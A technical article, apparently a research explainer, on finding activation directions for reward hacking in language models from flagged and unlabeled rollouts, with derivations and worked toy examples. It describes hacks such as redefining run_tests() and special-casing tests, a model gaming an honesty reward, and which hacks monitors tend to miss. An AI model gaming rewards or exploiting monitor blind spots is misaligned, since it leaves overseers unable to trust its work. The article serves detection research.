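# Finding directions for undesired model behaviors from flagged and unlabeled examples

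## Directions, contrastive pairs and why pairs may be missing

In research on language models, a direction is a vector in a model's activations along which examples with some behavior differ from examples without it. Researchers have computed directions for refusing a request, for telling the truth and, more recently, for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task its developers intended. A developer can use a direction to detect the behavior while the model runs or to reduce it.

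The usual way to compute a direction starts from matched examples with and without the behavior. Developers often lack such examples for the behaviors that worry them most. Instead, they tend to have a modest number of rollouts (complete attempts by a model at a task, with its reasoning, actions and output) that a person or a program has flagged, and a very large number that nobody has checked.

### Activations and directions

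A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a series of layers. At every layer and token, it produces a vector of numbers, usually several thousand of them, called activations. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) write this vector as h_{l,i} for layer l and token position i. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The vector is therefore a running sum across the layers, called the residual stream. Later layers have little other input, so researchers look for traces of a behavior in the residual stream and intervene there to change it.

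A direction is a vector v in the same space. Researchers usually scale it to length one. To read it, they project an activation h onto it by computing p = v·h, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. To steer with it, they change the activation while the model is generating text, most simply by adding a multiple of v, so that h′ = h + αv. A positive α strengthens the behavior, and a negative α suppresses it.

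Suppose a model had only two activations per token and hacking moved them by (3, 4). Scaled to length one, the hacking direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). On task B, the honest attempt sits at (0, 0) and the hacking attempt at (3, 4). Their projections onto v are 0 and 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5, so a monitor that raises an alarm above 4 catches the hack. Steering with α = −5 moves the hack from (3, 4) to (0, 0), where the honest attempt was.

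However, addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those that needed no correction. An honest attempt at a different task, task A, might be at (6, 0), with a projection of 3.6. The same addition would move it to (3, −4), where the model's activations may never normally be. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses activation capping, h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v, which changes an activation only if its projection exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 4, the cap leaves the honest attempt at (6, 0) and moves the hack from (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2).

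A real network may not store a behavior this neatly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that researchers have found linear directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, but also reports that steering works on average while failing or backfiring on individual examples. Braun attributes this to the fact that a single straight line is sometimes a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior. A direction can therefore detect a behavior well but fail to control it.

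### The standard recipe and what pairing cancels

The standard recipe, as Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AutoLexSteer*, takes two sets of closely matched prompts, one that elicits the behavior and one that does not, and subtracts the average activation of the second set from that of the first. The result is the difference in means. With n contrastive pairs, meaning pairs of examples that match in everything except the behavior, it is

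v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Averaging first and subtracting afterwards gives the same vector, but the pairwise form makes it easier to see why matching matters. Write each activation as a part t that comes from the topic, length, format and task, plus a part s that comes from the behavior. The two members of a pair share t, so it drops out, and only the average of s remains. Without matching, the recipe returns

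v = s̄ + (t̄₊ − t̄₋)

and the bracket holds whatever else distinguished the two groups. (This is an idealization. Where the task and the behavior interact inside the network, the cancellation is only partial.)

If we add a hacking attempt at task A to the toy model, at (9, 4), both pairs differ by (3, 4) and the recipe returns the right direction, v. But suppose we have only a hack from task B and an honest attempt from task A. Their difference is (−3, 4), which gives w = (−0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. The cosine between v and w is only 0.28, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

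| Attempt | Activation | Projection on v (matched) | Projection on w (unmatched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, task A | (6, 0) | 3.6 | −3.6 |
| Honest, task B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hack, task A | (9, 4) | 8.6 | −2.2 |
| Hack, task B | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.4 |

Along w, the hack on task A scores below the honest attempt on task B. But w perfectly separates the two examples used to compute it, so whoever computed it would have seen no sign of this problem.

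Wang and colleagues note that the two sets often differ in length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing, and that the direction may encode those differences instead of the intended concept. Their own experiments show how much care matching takes, even when researchers control both sets. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they ask it to guess a word from each of two lists of clues. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but one adds "teller" and "account" while the other adds "bonds" and "reserve". They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generate 500 such contrasts for each pair of words, then filtered out about three quarters of them, including any where the lists differed in length by more than two tokens.

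Each pair also yields its own difference vector, so researchers can check whether these vectors agree. They cannot do this with two unmatched sets of examples. Across 36 datasets of assistant behaviors, Braun found that steering was more reliable where the vectors pointed the same way.

### Reward hacking and how training reinforces it

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study a loophole that makes a good running example. They give a model a programming problem and tell it that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but they never show it the function. The model can define its own run_tests(), such as one that checks nothing, and the environment will run the model's version. A solution earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the loophole check. An honest solution and a successful hack therefore both earn 3.5, while an honest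 failure that compiles earns 0.5.

Reinforcement learning turns these scores into changes in the model. Deng and colleagues use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, 16 to 64 of them in their experiments. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward q with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group:

a = (q − μ) / σ

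It then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts more likely if their a is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that in a group of eight, one attempt overwrites the tests and seven fail honestly. The mean reward is 0.875, the hack gets a = +2.65, and each honest failure gets about −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces a single chance hack on a hard problem. Deng and colleagues also found that larger groups can make hacks take over earlier, and they suggest this is because more attempts give a rare hack more chances to occur.

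### Why pairs may be missing

All attempts in a group address the same problem, so pairing a hack with another attempt from its group holds the task fixed. But the other attempts may differ from the hack in length and strategy, and nobody has checked which of them are honest. On a hard problem, the honest attempts may all fail, so the contrast would mix hacking with getting a passing score. Late in a training run that has gone wrong, there may be hardly any honest attempts.

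Meek and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests are deliberately wrong, so that no honest solution can pass. Because a successful hack there cannot be paired with a successful honest solution, they compared sentences within a rollout instead. They averaged the activations over sentences that a judge model had labeled as hacking and subtracted the average over the rest of the same rollout. They did the same for sentences in which the model declined to hack.

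The two resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.35, though one would expect them to be nearly unrelated or opposed. Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. Meek and colleagues point out that both sorts of sentence mark a decision, usually shortly before the model takes an action, so both vectors may well contain a component for finishing the task. Anyone who had computed only the hacking vector would not have noticed that component. They removed it by subtracting the decline vector from the hacking vector. This is a good fix, but it also requires labels for the opposite behavior.

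Their corpus held 103 rollouts, 42 of them successful hacks, and a rollout took about three hours on average on a high-end GPU. They say they fitted their vectors on so few natural hacks because collecting them was expensive.

A developer can write contrastive pairs by hand only for hacks they already know about, for example by showing the same problem and code once with an honest test function and once with a rigged one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of unforeseen behavior from the training of its Claude Mythos Preview model. In February 2026, staff saw that the model had begun to address remarks to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments, even when the task had never mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Probably nobody would have thought to write a contrastive pair for either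 habit beforehand. Anthropic rolled back three days of training, and it reports that by that spring reward hacks and misconfigured environments were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

The remaining option is to produce hacks on demand. For instance, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on School of Reward Hacks, a public dataset of hacking examples, and trained a monitor to distinguish the activations of the hacking version from those of a benign control. This method can supply as many examples as needed. But the hacking and benign activations come from differently trained models, so the contrast between them includes everything that the fine-tuning changed.

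Evidence from neighboring behaviors is mixed on whether hacks made on request resemble those that arise on their own. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports on probes (small linear classifiers that read activations) trained on two datasets, one of which contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. On scenarios such as concealing insider trading, the probe reached an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999, where AUC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one. This is a strong result given how much the training data differed from the test scenarios. However, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog calls earlier results with lie detectors discouraging. One hypothesis in the post is that the detectors learned the wrong features because they were trained on "off-policy" lies, which the model would not have told unprompted.

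For reward hacking, the most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues (2026). According to the summary in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), they found that monitors trained on hacks elicited by a prompt often fail to generalize to hacks that arise during reinforcement learning. This result is about monitors in general, but a direction computed from elicited hacks would probably have the same weakness. If only one side of each pair contains the instruction to hack, the difference in means includes the model's response to being told to cheat as well as the cheating itself.

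### What remains without pairs

Without pairs, a developer has a flagged set F and an unlabeled pool U. F contains the rollouts that a person, a rule or a judge model has marked as hacks. U is a random sample of all rollouts, and an unknown share π of them (the class prior) are also hacks. For example, if F has 200 rollouts, U has 100,000 and π is 2 percent, then U contains 2,000 hacks, ten times as many as F.

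Treating every unflagged example as honest is risky, as Kezendirane's experiments show. In one of them, scripted episodes showed an agent inflating its score by completing orders outside its assignment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acting as the monitor, flagged none of 25 such episodes, although it usually described the action correctly. A developer relying on its flags would have labeled all 25 honest. The same model had caught 9 of 14 attempts at exploits that its prompt named.

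Even a rollout that passes the real tests may be a hack. Deng and colleagues count a correct solution as a hack if the model also supplied a rigged run_tests(). Conversely, ordinary mistakes in Kezendirane's task can leave the same gap between visible score and real progress as an exploit does, so a direction that tracks only the gap would wrongly flag them.

The natural target is the true difference, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, which is the average activation of all hacks minus that of all honest rollouts. However, δ isolates hacking less well than a direction from pairs does. If a model hacks mostly on hard problems, δ will contain a component for difficulty. In the toy model, if hacks occurred only on task B and honest work only on task A, δ would still be (−3, 4) even with perfect labels. Estimating δ from F and U makes up for missing labels, but the lack of matched pairs needs separate controls or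 tests.

This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where the training data include labeled examples of both classes and subtraction gives δ. One-class detection, which learns what a single class looks like, could describe the rollouts in F but wouldn't use U to learn how they differ from everyday work. A fully unsupervised search would look for structure in U alone. It might well find a strong direction, but there would be no reason to think that direction represents hacking rather than, say, the programming language of the task.

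Learning from F and U together is called positive-unlabeled learning. Its simplest form assumes that every hack was equally likely to be flagged. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on reward hacking, from flags to a tested direction, so the case for it rests on derivations, measurements of language models that cover parts of the procedure, and results from other kinds of data.

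## What subtracting the unlabeled average recovers

If the flags are correct and every hack was equally likely to be flagged, a developer can recover the direction of δ by subtracting the average activation of U from the average activation of F. This does not require any rollouts known to be honest. The hacks in U shorten the resulting vector but do not change its direction.

### The identity

Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, describe flagging by a probability e(x), the chance that a hack x gets a flag. Its average over all hacks is the label frequency c. If f₊ is the distribution of all hacks, the flagged ones follow

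f_F(x) = (e(x) / c) · f₊(x)

The random-flagging assumption (SCAR, for "selected completely at random") sets e(x) = c for every hack. The ratio is then 1, and F is a random sample of all hacks. The rest is arithmetic on averages:

1. With correct, random flags, the average of F is the average of all hacks: mean(F) = μ₊.
2. U mixes hacks and honest rollouts in the proportions π and 1 − π: mean(U) = πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋.
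3. Subtracting gives mean(F) − mean(U) = μ₊ − πμ₊ − (1 − π)μ₋ = (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋) = (1 − π)δ.

As long as the pool contains some honest rollouts, 1 − π is positive and the vector points the same way as δ. The developer needs π only to recover δ's length. The argument uses only averages, so it doesn't require the activations to follow a particular distribution or the hacks to be separable from honest rollouts. Subtracting the unlabeled average does not remove any task differences that δ contains.

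In the toy model with two activations, suppose hacks are split evenly between tasks A and B, and so are honest attempts. Hacks then average (6, 4), honest attempts average (3, 0), and δ is (3, 4). If 30 percent of the pool are hacks, the pool's average is 0.3·(6, 4) + 0.7·(3, 0) = (3.9, 1.2). Subtracting that from (6, 4) leaves (2.1, 2.8), which is 0.7 times (3, 4). Scaled to length one, it is (0.6, 0.8), the same direction that matched pairs gave.

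### One sample or two

So far U has been a random sample of all rollouts, drawn separately from F. In practice, a developer may instead take one batch of rollouts, flag some, and use whatever is left as the pool. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, work out the difference between these two settings. Removing the flagged hacks lowers the share of hacks in the remaining pool to

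π′ = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

For example, if π = 0.3, then 300 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks. If c = 0.5, the developer flags 150 of them, which leaves 150 hacks in a pool of 850, so π′ is 0.176. The identity still holds with π′ in place of π, and the factor in front of δ becomes (1 − π)/(1 − πc), or 0.82.

| Pool | Share of hacks | Pool average | mean(F) minus pool average | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
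| Random sample of all rollouts | 0.30 | (3.9, 1.2) | (2.1, 2.8) | 3.5 |
| Rollouts left after flagging | 0.176 | (3.53, 0.71) | (2.47, 3.29) | 4.1 |
| Honest rollouts only | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |

All three differences have the same direction. The setting matters more for classifiers, because many training methods for positive-unlabeled data correct for the hidden positives with a formula that assumes one setting or the other. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk found that the wrong formula makes a significant difference, especially when at least half of the positives are labeled. The setting hardly matters when flags are rare. If a developer flagged 200 of the 2,000 hacks in a batch of 100,000 rollouts, removing them would lower the share of hacks from 2 percent to 1.8 percent.

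A mismatch between the two samples is more dangerous. The identity requires the hacks and honest rollouts in U to come from the same population as those behind F. If the flags come from this week's coding tasks and the pool from last month's, the subtraction also includes, at full strength, everything else that changed between the two. Drawing one batch and flagging examples within it avoids this.

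### Whitening with the pool's covariance

The difference in means, δ, treats all coordinates alike, even if some vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to hacking. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. Its direction is Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that this is the same as a difference in means on whitened activations, which are rescaled to remove the shared variation.

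Σ should be the covariance within each class, which a developer without labels cannot compute. They can compute the covariance of the pool, which also includes the spread between the two classes. If hacks and honest rollouts share the covariance Σ, then

Σ_U = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

The extra term stretches the pool only along δ. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, a rule for inverting a matrix after such an addition,

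Σ_U⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / (1 + π(1 − π)D²), where D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The denominator is a single number, so the extra term again affects only the vector's length. A developer who whitens mean(F) − mean(U) with the pool's covariance therefore gets the direction that full labels would have given. An unlabeled pool of 100,000 rollouts is also large enough to determine a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions, which a few hundred flagged rollouts cannot do.

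As a numerical check, suppose each class in the toy model has a variance of 10 in the first coordinate, mostly from the task, and 1 in the second. Then Σ⁻¹δ = (0.3, 4). With π = 0.3, the pool's covariance has 11.89 and 4.36 on the diagonal and 2.52 off it, and Σ_U⁻¹δ is (0.066, 0.879), which is (0.3, 4) divided by 4.55. Along this whitened direction, which relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, the two class averages are 4.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.4 along the plain difference in means.

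When the two classes have different covariances, the same algebra holds with Σ replaced by the weighted average πΣ₊ + (1 − π)Σ₋, so the whitened direction depends on π. Suppose honest rollouts have variances 10 and 1 as before, but hacks have 1 and 10. The whitened direction is (0.09, 1.00) in a pool with 2 percent hacks and (0.36, 0.93) in a pool with 30 percent. A developer who recomputed it as hacking spread through a training run would see it turn by about 15 degrees, although neither class had changed. For each mixture, it would still be the direction that best separates the averages relative to the spread within classes. But the best boundary between two normal distributions with different covariances is curved, so no single direction can separate them as well. The direction of the unwhitened difference in means does not depend on π.

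### When logistic regression keeps the direction

Many developers would skip the averages and train a classifier to tell F from U, usually by logistic regression. Logistic regression models the probability of a flag as g(bᵀx + a), where g(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1, and the coefficient vector b serves as the direction. Suppose the probability that a rollout is a hack follows such a curve, with coefficients β. Under random flagging, the probability of a flag is c times that probability, so it levels off at c instead of 1, and logistic regression fits a curve of the wrong shape.

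The fit can still recover the direction of β. Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Łazęcka (2020) show in *Different strategies of fitting logistic regression for positive and unlabelled data* that b is a multiple of β if the average of x, among examples with the same score βᵀx, moves along a straight line as the score changes. Normal distributions and others with elliptical contours meet this condition. For normal features centered at zero, they also prove that the multiple is at most c, so flagging one hack in ten shrinks the coefficients at least tenfold.

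A pool that contains both hacks and honest rollouts is not a single normal cloud. However, two normal clouds with a shared covariance also meet the condition. In that case β = Σ⁻¹δ, and the average of x at a given score is

μ₋ + δ(βᵀx − βᵀμ₋) / D²

for hacks and honest rollouts alike, which is a straight line along δ. So where whitening works perfectly, logistic regression finds the same direction.

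Logistic regression goes wrong when a coordinate varies nonlinearly with the score. Suppose one coordinate tracks verbosity, which rises steeply among the highest-scoring rollouts but is no evidence of hacking once the score is known. Its correct weight is zero, but logistic regression would probably give it a negative weight, because that bends the fitted curve downward at high scores, where the true curve levels off. The resulting direction would then partly track terseness.

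Drawing F and U separately doesn't change any of this. Song, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels*, show that it shifts only the intercept a of the underlying model. As one remedy, Teisseyre and colleagues propose fitting the right shape, c·g(bᵀx + a), and estimating c along with the coefficients. But Song and colleagues warn that such an estimate of the labeling rate depends entirely on the assumed form of the curve, and that small departures from that form can change the estimate a lot.

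The empirical support comes from experiments by Teisseyre and colleagues on ordinary classification data (nine benchmark datasets and simulated data with three features). *Enhancing naive classifier for positive unlabeled data based on logistic regression approach* (2023) reports that a classifier based on the same near-agreement of directions, with its intercept chosen separately, matched or beat its competitors on several real datasets. For a developer who only wants a direction, the difference in means seems the safer default because it needs none of these conditions.

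### Mean-centring in language models

Researchers have already used this subtraction on language models, though for a different reason. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to steer a model toward the style of a dataset when no opposite dataset existed. They started from the fact that a model's activations do not cluster around zero but sit off to one side. They wrote each activation from the target dataset as

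xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

where f is the behavior, b is an offset common to all activations and vᵢ is noise. Averaging removes most of the noise but leaves b. They therefore subtracted the average activation over a sample of the model's general training text, which approximates b, and called the method mean-centring.

Jorgensen and colleagues' target dataset corresponds to F, and their general text to U. They treat the general text as pure background, though some of it presumably shows the target behavior too. By the identity, this overlap shortens the difference vector but doesn't change its direction.

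Jorgensen and colleagues computed vectors for GPT-2 XL from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the words closest to each vector. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", while sports gave "victorious" and "triumph". Steering GPT-2 Small with the centred vectors put more words from the target genre in its stories.

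They also had GPT-2 Small continue the first halves of toxic comments. A centred vector computed from "loving" text reduced toxicity more than either the uncentred vector or one computed from the single pair of prompts "Love" and "Hate", although one pair of words is a weak baseline. In a third experiment, they steered the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to perform tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 percent, but it did not help at every layer. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, later tested GPT-J on five of these tasks, using the best layer and settings for each method. Centring helped on all five, and on country capitals it doubled accuracy from 32 to 64 percent.

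These experiments compare centred vectors with uncentred ones, so they show that subtracting a general average is far better than subtracting nothing. They do not measure what a developer loses by subtracting U instead of known honest rollouts. The models were also small and old, and the behaviors were much simpler than reward hacking. Jorgensen and colleagues mention evidence that activations form distinct clusters. Such clustering could violate the condition for logistic regression but would not affect the averages.

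### Random or opposite negatives

A developer who can produce examples of the opposite behavior might prefer to subtract those. If μₒ is their average activation, the result is

μ₊ − μₒ = δ + (μ₋ − μₒ)

The bracketed term captures how ordinary rollouts differ from the opposite ones. If ordinary behavior lies on a straight line between the undesired behavior and its opposite, the term lengthens the vector without changing its direction, which makes the vector easier to estimate. Otherwise, it changes the vector's direction. Meek and colleagues computed vectors for hacking and for declining to hack, and the two were far from pointing in opposite directions, even though declining is a natural opposite of hacking. Subtracting the decline vector removed what the two shared, which random negatives might have left in, but it also introduced whatever is specific to declining.

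*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) defines two kinds of negative examples, opposite and random, and uses them to steer eleven language models. For each of 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and lying, Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that express the concept and, as opposite negatives, 500 that express its negation. The random negatives, which the main experiments use, are 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. As the steering strength increased, the concept appeared in more of the outputs, mostly along an S-shaped curve, while the model got worse at predicting ordinary text.

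So random negatives are good enough for steering, at least for concepts that show up in word choice. But each experiment uses only one type of negative, and the study is about how strongly to steer, so it does not show which type is better. Its random negatives also differ from its positives in more than the concept, because in most cases a different model wrote them without any instructions. An unlabeled pool from the same model and tasks as the flagged examples would be a cleaner choice. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that steering still worked with only 10 texts on each side, which is surprising because an average of 10 activations should be noisy.

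### How many flags it takes

The identity describes averages over unlimited data. With n_F flagged rollouts and n_U unlabeled ones, both averages contain sampling error. If every coordinate has standard deviation σ within its class and there are d coordinates, the expected squared length of the error in the difference is about

dσ²(1/n_F + 1/n_U)

Enlarging the pool shrinks only the second term. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the same result for directions computed from a fixed set of concept examples and N random ones, where the variance due to the random examples falls as 1/N. With 200 flags and a pool of 100,000, the squared error from F is 500 times the squared error from U. Each new flag would then help, but more unlabeled rollouts would barely reduce the total error.

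The error is spread over all d coordinates, and the signal (1 − π)δ lies along one direction. The cosine between the estimate and δ is therefore roughly

cos ≈ (1 − π)‖δ‖ / √[(1 − π)²‖δ‖² + dσ²(1/n_F + 1/n_U)]

The table uses d = 4,096, σ = 1, a true difference of length 5, π = 0.02 and a pool of 100,000. It also gives the AUC the estimate would achieve as a detector if the activations were normally distributed.

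| Flagged rollouts | Cosine with δ | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.9997 |

Detection can work well even with a poor estimate of the direction. With 200 flags, the cosine is only 0.73, but the detector is already excellent because noise in thousands of unrelated coordinates barely affects the ranking. A poor estimate is a bigger problem for steering, which adds the whole vector, including its noise, to the activations. With 10 flags, about 94 percent of the vector's squared length is noise.

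The factor 1 − π shortens the signal but not the error, so reaching a given cosine takes 1/(1 − π)² times as many flags as it would with known honest rollouts. That is about 4 percent more at π = 0.02, about twice as many at π = 0.3 and a hundred times as many at π = 0.9. Late in a training run, when hacking dominates, a developer would do better to use a pool from before it spread, provided that little else has changed.

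Real activations vary more in some coordinates than in others. The total error depends on the sum of the coordinates' variances, which differs between models and layers, so the table shows only how the error scales. Matched pairs avoid much of this error. For example, each of Braun's pairs was the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, so the variation between questions largely cancelled. Flagged and unlabeled rollouts share no prompts, so a developer will probably need more flagged rollouts than pairs.

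They can check this on their own data by splitting F and U in half, computing a direction from each half and taking the cosine r between the two. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives that r should be about 1/(1 + 4/κ) when both classes have n examples, where κ = n‖δ‖²/(dσ²). Its simulations matched the formula to within 0.0015. The same reasoning implies that the direction from all the data has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the direction it is estimating, so a low r makes the estimate look worse than it is. In the example with 200 flags, r would be only 0.37, which corresponds to the 0.73 in the table. A high r rules out sampling error but not biased flags, because both halves would share the bias.

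In experiments from 2025, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. They used 1 to 10 positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). On average across the five best types of probe, the larger set of negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent rose by 0.093 and 0.034, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC nearly disappeared.

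The error formula may explain why the gains are modest. With equally few examples on both sides, each side contributes half of the squared error. Unlimited negatives remove one half, which has the same effect as doubling the positives. In the example above, with 10 positives and 10 known negatives, this would raise the AUC from 0.73 to 0.80. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured a similar gain, but the match is partly luck, because the result depends on the length chosen for δ and most of their probes were not differences in means.

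They also had GPT-4o mini write more positives in the style of the real spam examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class got much worse, possibly because repetitive synthetic examples shift the average toward their own style. A difference in means would be vulnerable to the same problem.

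These experiments used only known negatives. The identity implies that replacing them with an unlabeled pool should make little difference when the behavior is rare and the flags are random, but Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this. The benefit of extra negatives was also less clear on new data. When they applied the spam probes to text messages instead of emails, adding negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate by 0.031.

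## Which rollouts get flagged, and how selection tilts the direction

Subtracting the unlabeled average recovers the direction of δ only if F is a fair sample of all hacks. But flags come from monitors, rules and reviewers that catch some hacks more easily than others. If a monitor catches only the crude ones, the resulting direction will partly represent crudeness.

Suppose a coding monitor encounters two types of hack. Some rollouts overwrite the tests, as in the run_tests() loophole. Others special-case the tests with a few lines that return the expected answers for the test inputs, surrounded by normal-looking code. The monitor never flags an honest rollout, but it catches overwriting more often than special-casing.

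### Three assumptions about flagging

Random flagging (SCAR) requires e(x) = c for every hack, so the monitor must be as likely to catch special-casing as overwriting, though that likelihood can be low. A monitor that catches 30 percent of each type meets the assumption. One that catches 90 percent of the overwriting and 10 percent of the special-casing violates it, even though it catches more hacks overall if the two types are equally common.

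In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) proposed a weaker assumption called SAR, for "selected at random". Under SAR, e(x) may depend on a rollout's recorded features but on nothing else. The 90/10 monitor satisfies SAR if the features reveal the type of hack, but not if its verdicts also depend on something unrecorded, such as a log of file changes that the developer did not keep. In *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) point out that nobody can model the flags properly in that case without recovering the missing variable.

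The probabilistic gap assumption is a special case of SAR in which clear cases get more flags. Bekker and Davis define the gap of a rollout as

Δ(x) = Pr(hack | x) − Pr(honest | x)

and require e(x) to increase with it. This seems to describe the coding monitor, since special-casing looks more like honest code than overwriting does. But the assumption also implies that two hacks with the same gap have the same chance of a flag. If x stands for the model's activations, special-casing may be just as plain there as overwriting, for instance because the model planned it in its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the final code would still miss it, which violates the gap assumption.

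### What selective flags do to the direction

The selection bias b is the mean activation of the flagged hacks minus that of all hacks, so mean(F) = μ₊ + b. The average of U is still πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋. Subtracting gives

mean(F) − mean(U) = (1 − π)δ + b

Because the monitor catches a share c of all hacks and misses the rest, b can also be written as

b = (1 − c)(μ_caught − μ_missed)

It therefore points from the hacks the monitor misses toward those it catches. More flags from the same monitor reduce the sampling error but do not change b. Removing the flagged rollouts from the pool does not help either, because this rescales the whole vector, including b.

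The class prior π affects only the first term. As hacking becomes more common, the useful part of the vector shrinks while b stays the same. If δ has length 1 and b has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to it, the cosine between the computed vector and δ is

cos = (1 − π) / √((1 − π)² + 0.25)

This is 0.88 at π = 0.05 but only 0.62 at π = 0.6.

In the toy model, where δ is (3, 4) and honest rollouts average (3, 0), suppose half the hacks overwrite the tests and average (8, 2.5), while the other half special-case them and average (4, 5.5). If the monitor catches only overwriting, b is (8, 2.5) − (6, 4) = (2, −1.5), which is again perpendicular to δ and half as long. Along δ itself, both types score 5 above honest rollouts. Along the computed direction, they come apart:

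| π | mean(F) − mean(U) | Cosine with δ | Overwriting, score above honest | Special-casing, score above honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (4.85, 2.30) | 0.88 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.30 | (4.10, 1.30) | 0.81 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.60 | (3.20, 0.10) | 0.62 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | (2.30, −1.10) | 0.20 | 3.4 | −1.5 |

Once π exceeds 0.75, special-casing scores below honest work. As π approaches 1, only b remains, and the vector separates caught hacks from uncaught ones. Steering against it might then turn overwriting into special-casing. The number of flags would fall, and the developer could easily mistake this for success.

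Selection is harmless when b is parallel to δ, because it then changes only the vector's length. This happens under the gap assumption if hacks and honest rollouts are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ. The gap then depends only on the score βᵀx, with β = Σ⁻¹δ, and hacks with higher scores lie further along δ on average. A monitor that is more likely to flag hacks with higher scores therefore lengthens the vector without turning it. A monitor can turn the vector if its flags depend on something else, such as the type of hack, the task or the length of the rollout.

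### How selective real flags are

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurements closest to the coding example. It combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking and had six language models judge 5,021 responses and agent transcripts, about two fifths of which came from one dataset of short tasks. Four of the models were 98 to 100 percent accurate on reward tampering, which includes overwriting a grading function. Their accuracy was 79 to 92 percent on evaluation gaming, which includes hardcoded answers, and lowest, at 54 to 72 percent, on exploits of the surrounding environment, such as changing a timeout, though there were at most 43 examples of these. The figures suggest that e(x) differs by type, although they are not flagging probabilities, because each category also includes clean examples.

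The same four models caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer of the hacks in two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than in the other four sources. Quan and colleagues caution that the sources also differ in task, type of hack and labeling, so length may not be the cause.

One of those two datasets is TRACE, from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). It has 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 generated them from a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers reviewed them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when given one trajectory at a time and 63 percent when given groups to compare, measured by macro F1, which combines missed hacks and false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given one trajectory at a time, all of its flags were correct but it missed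 most of the hacks, which is close to the situation that positive-unlabeled learning assumes.

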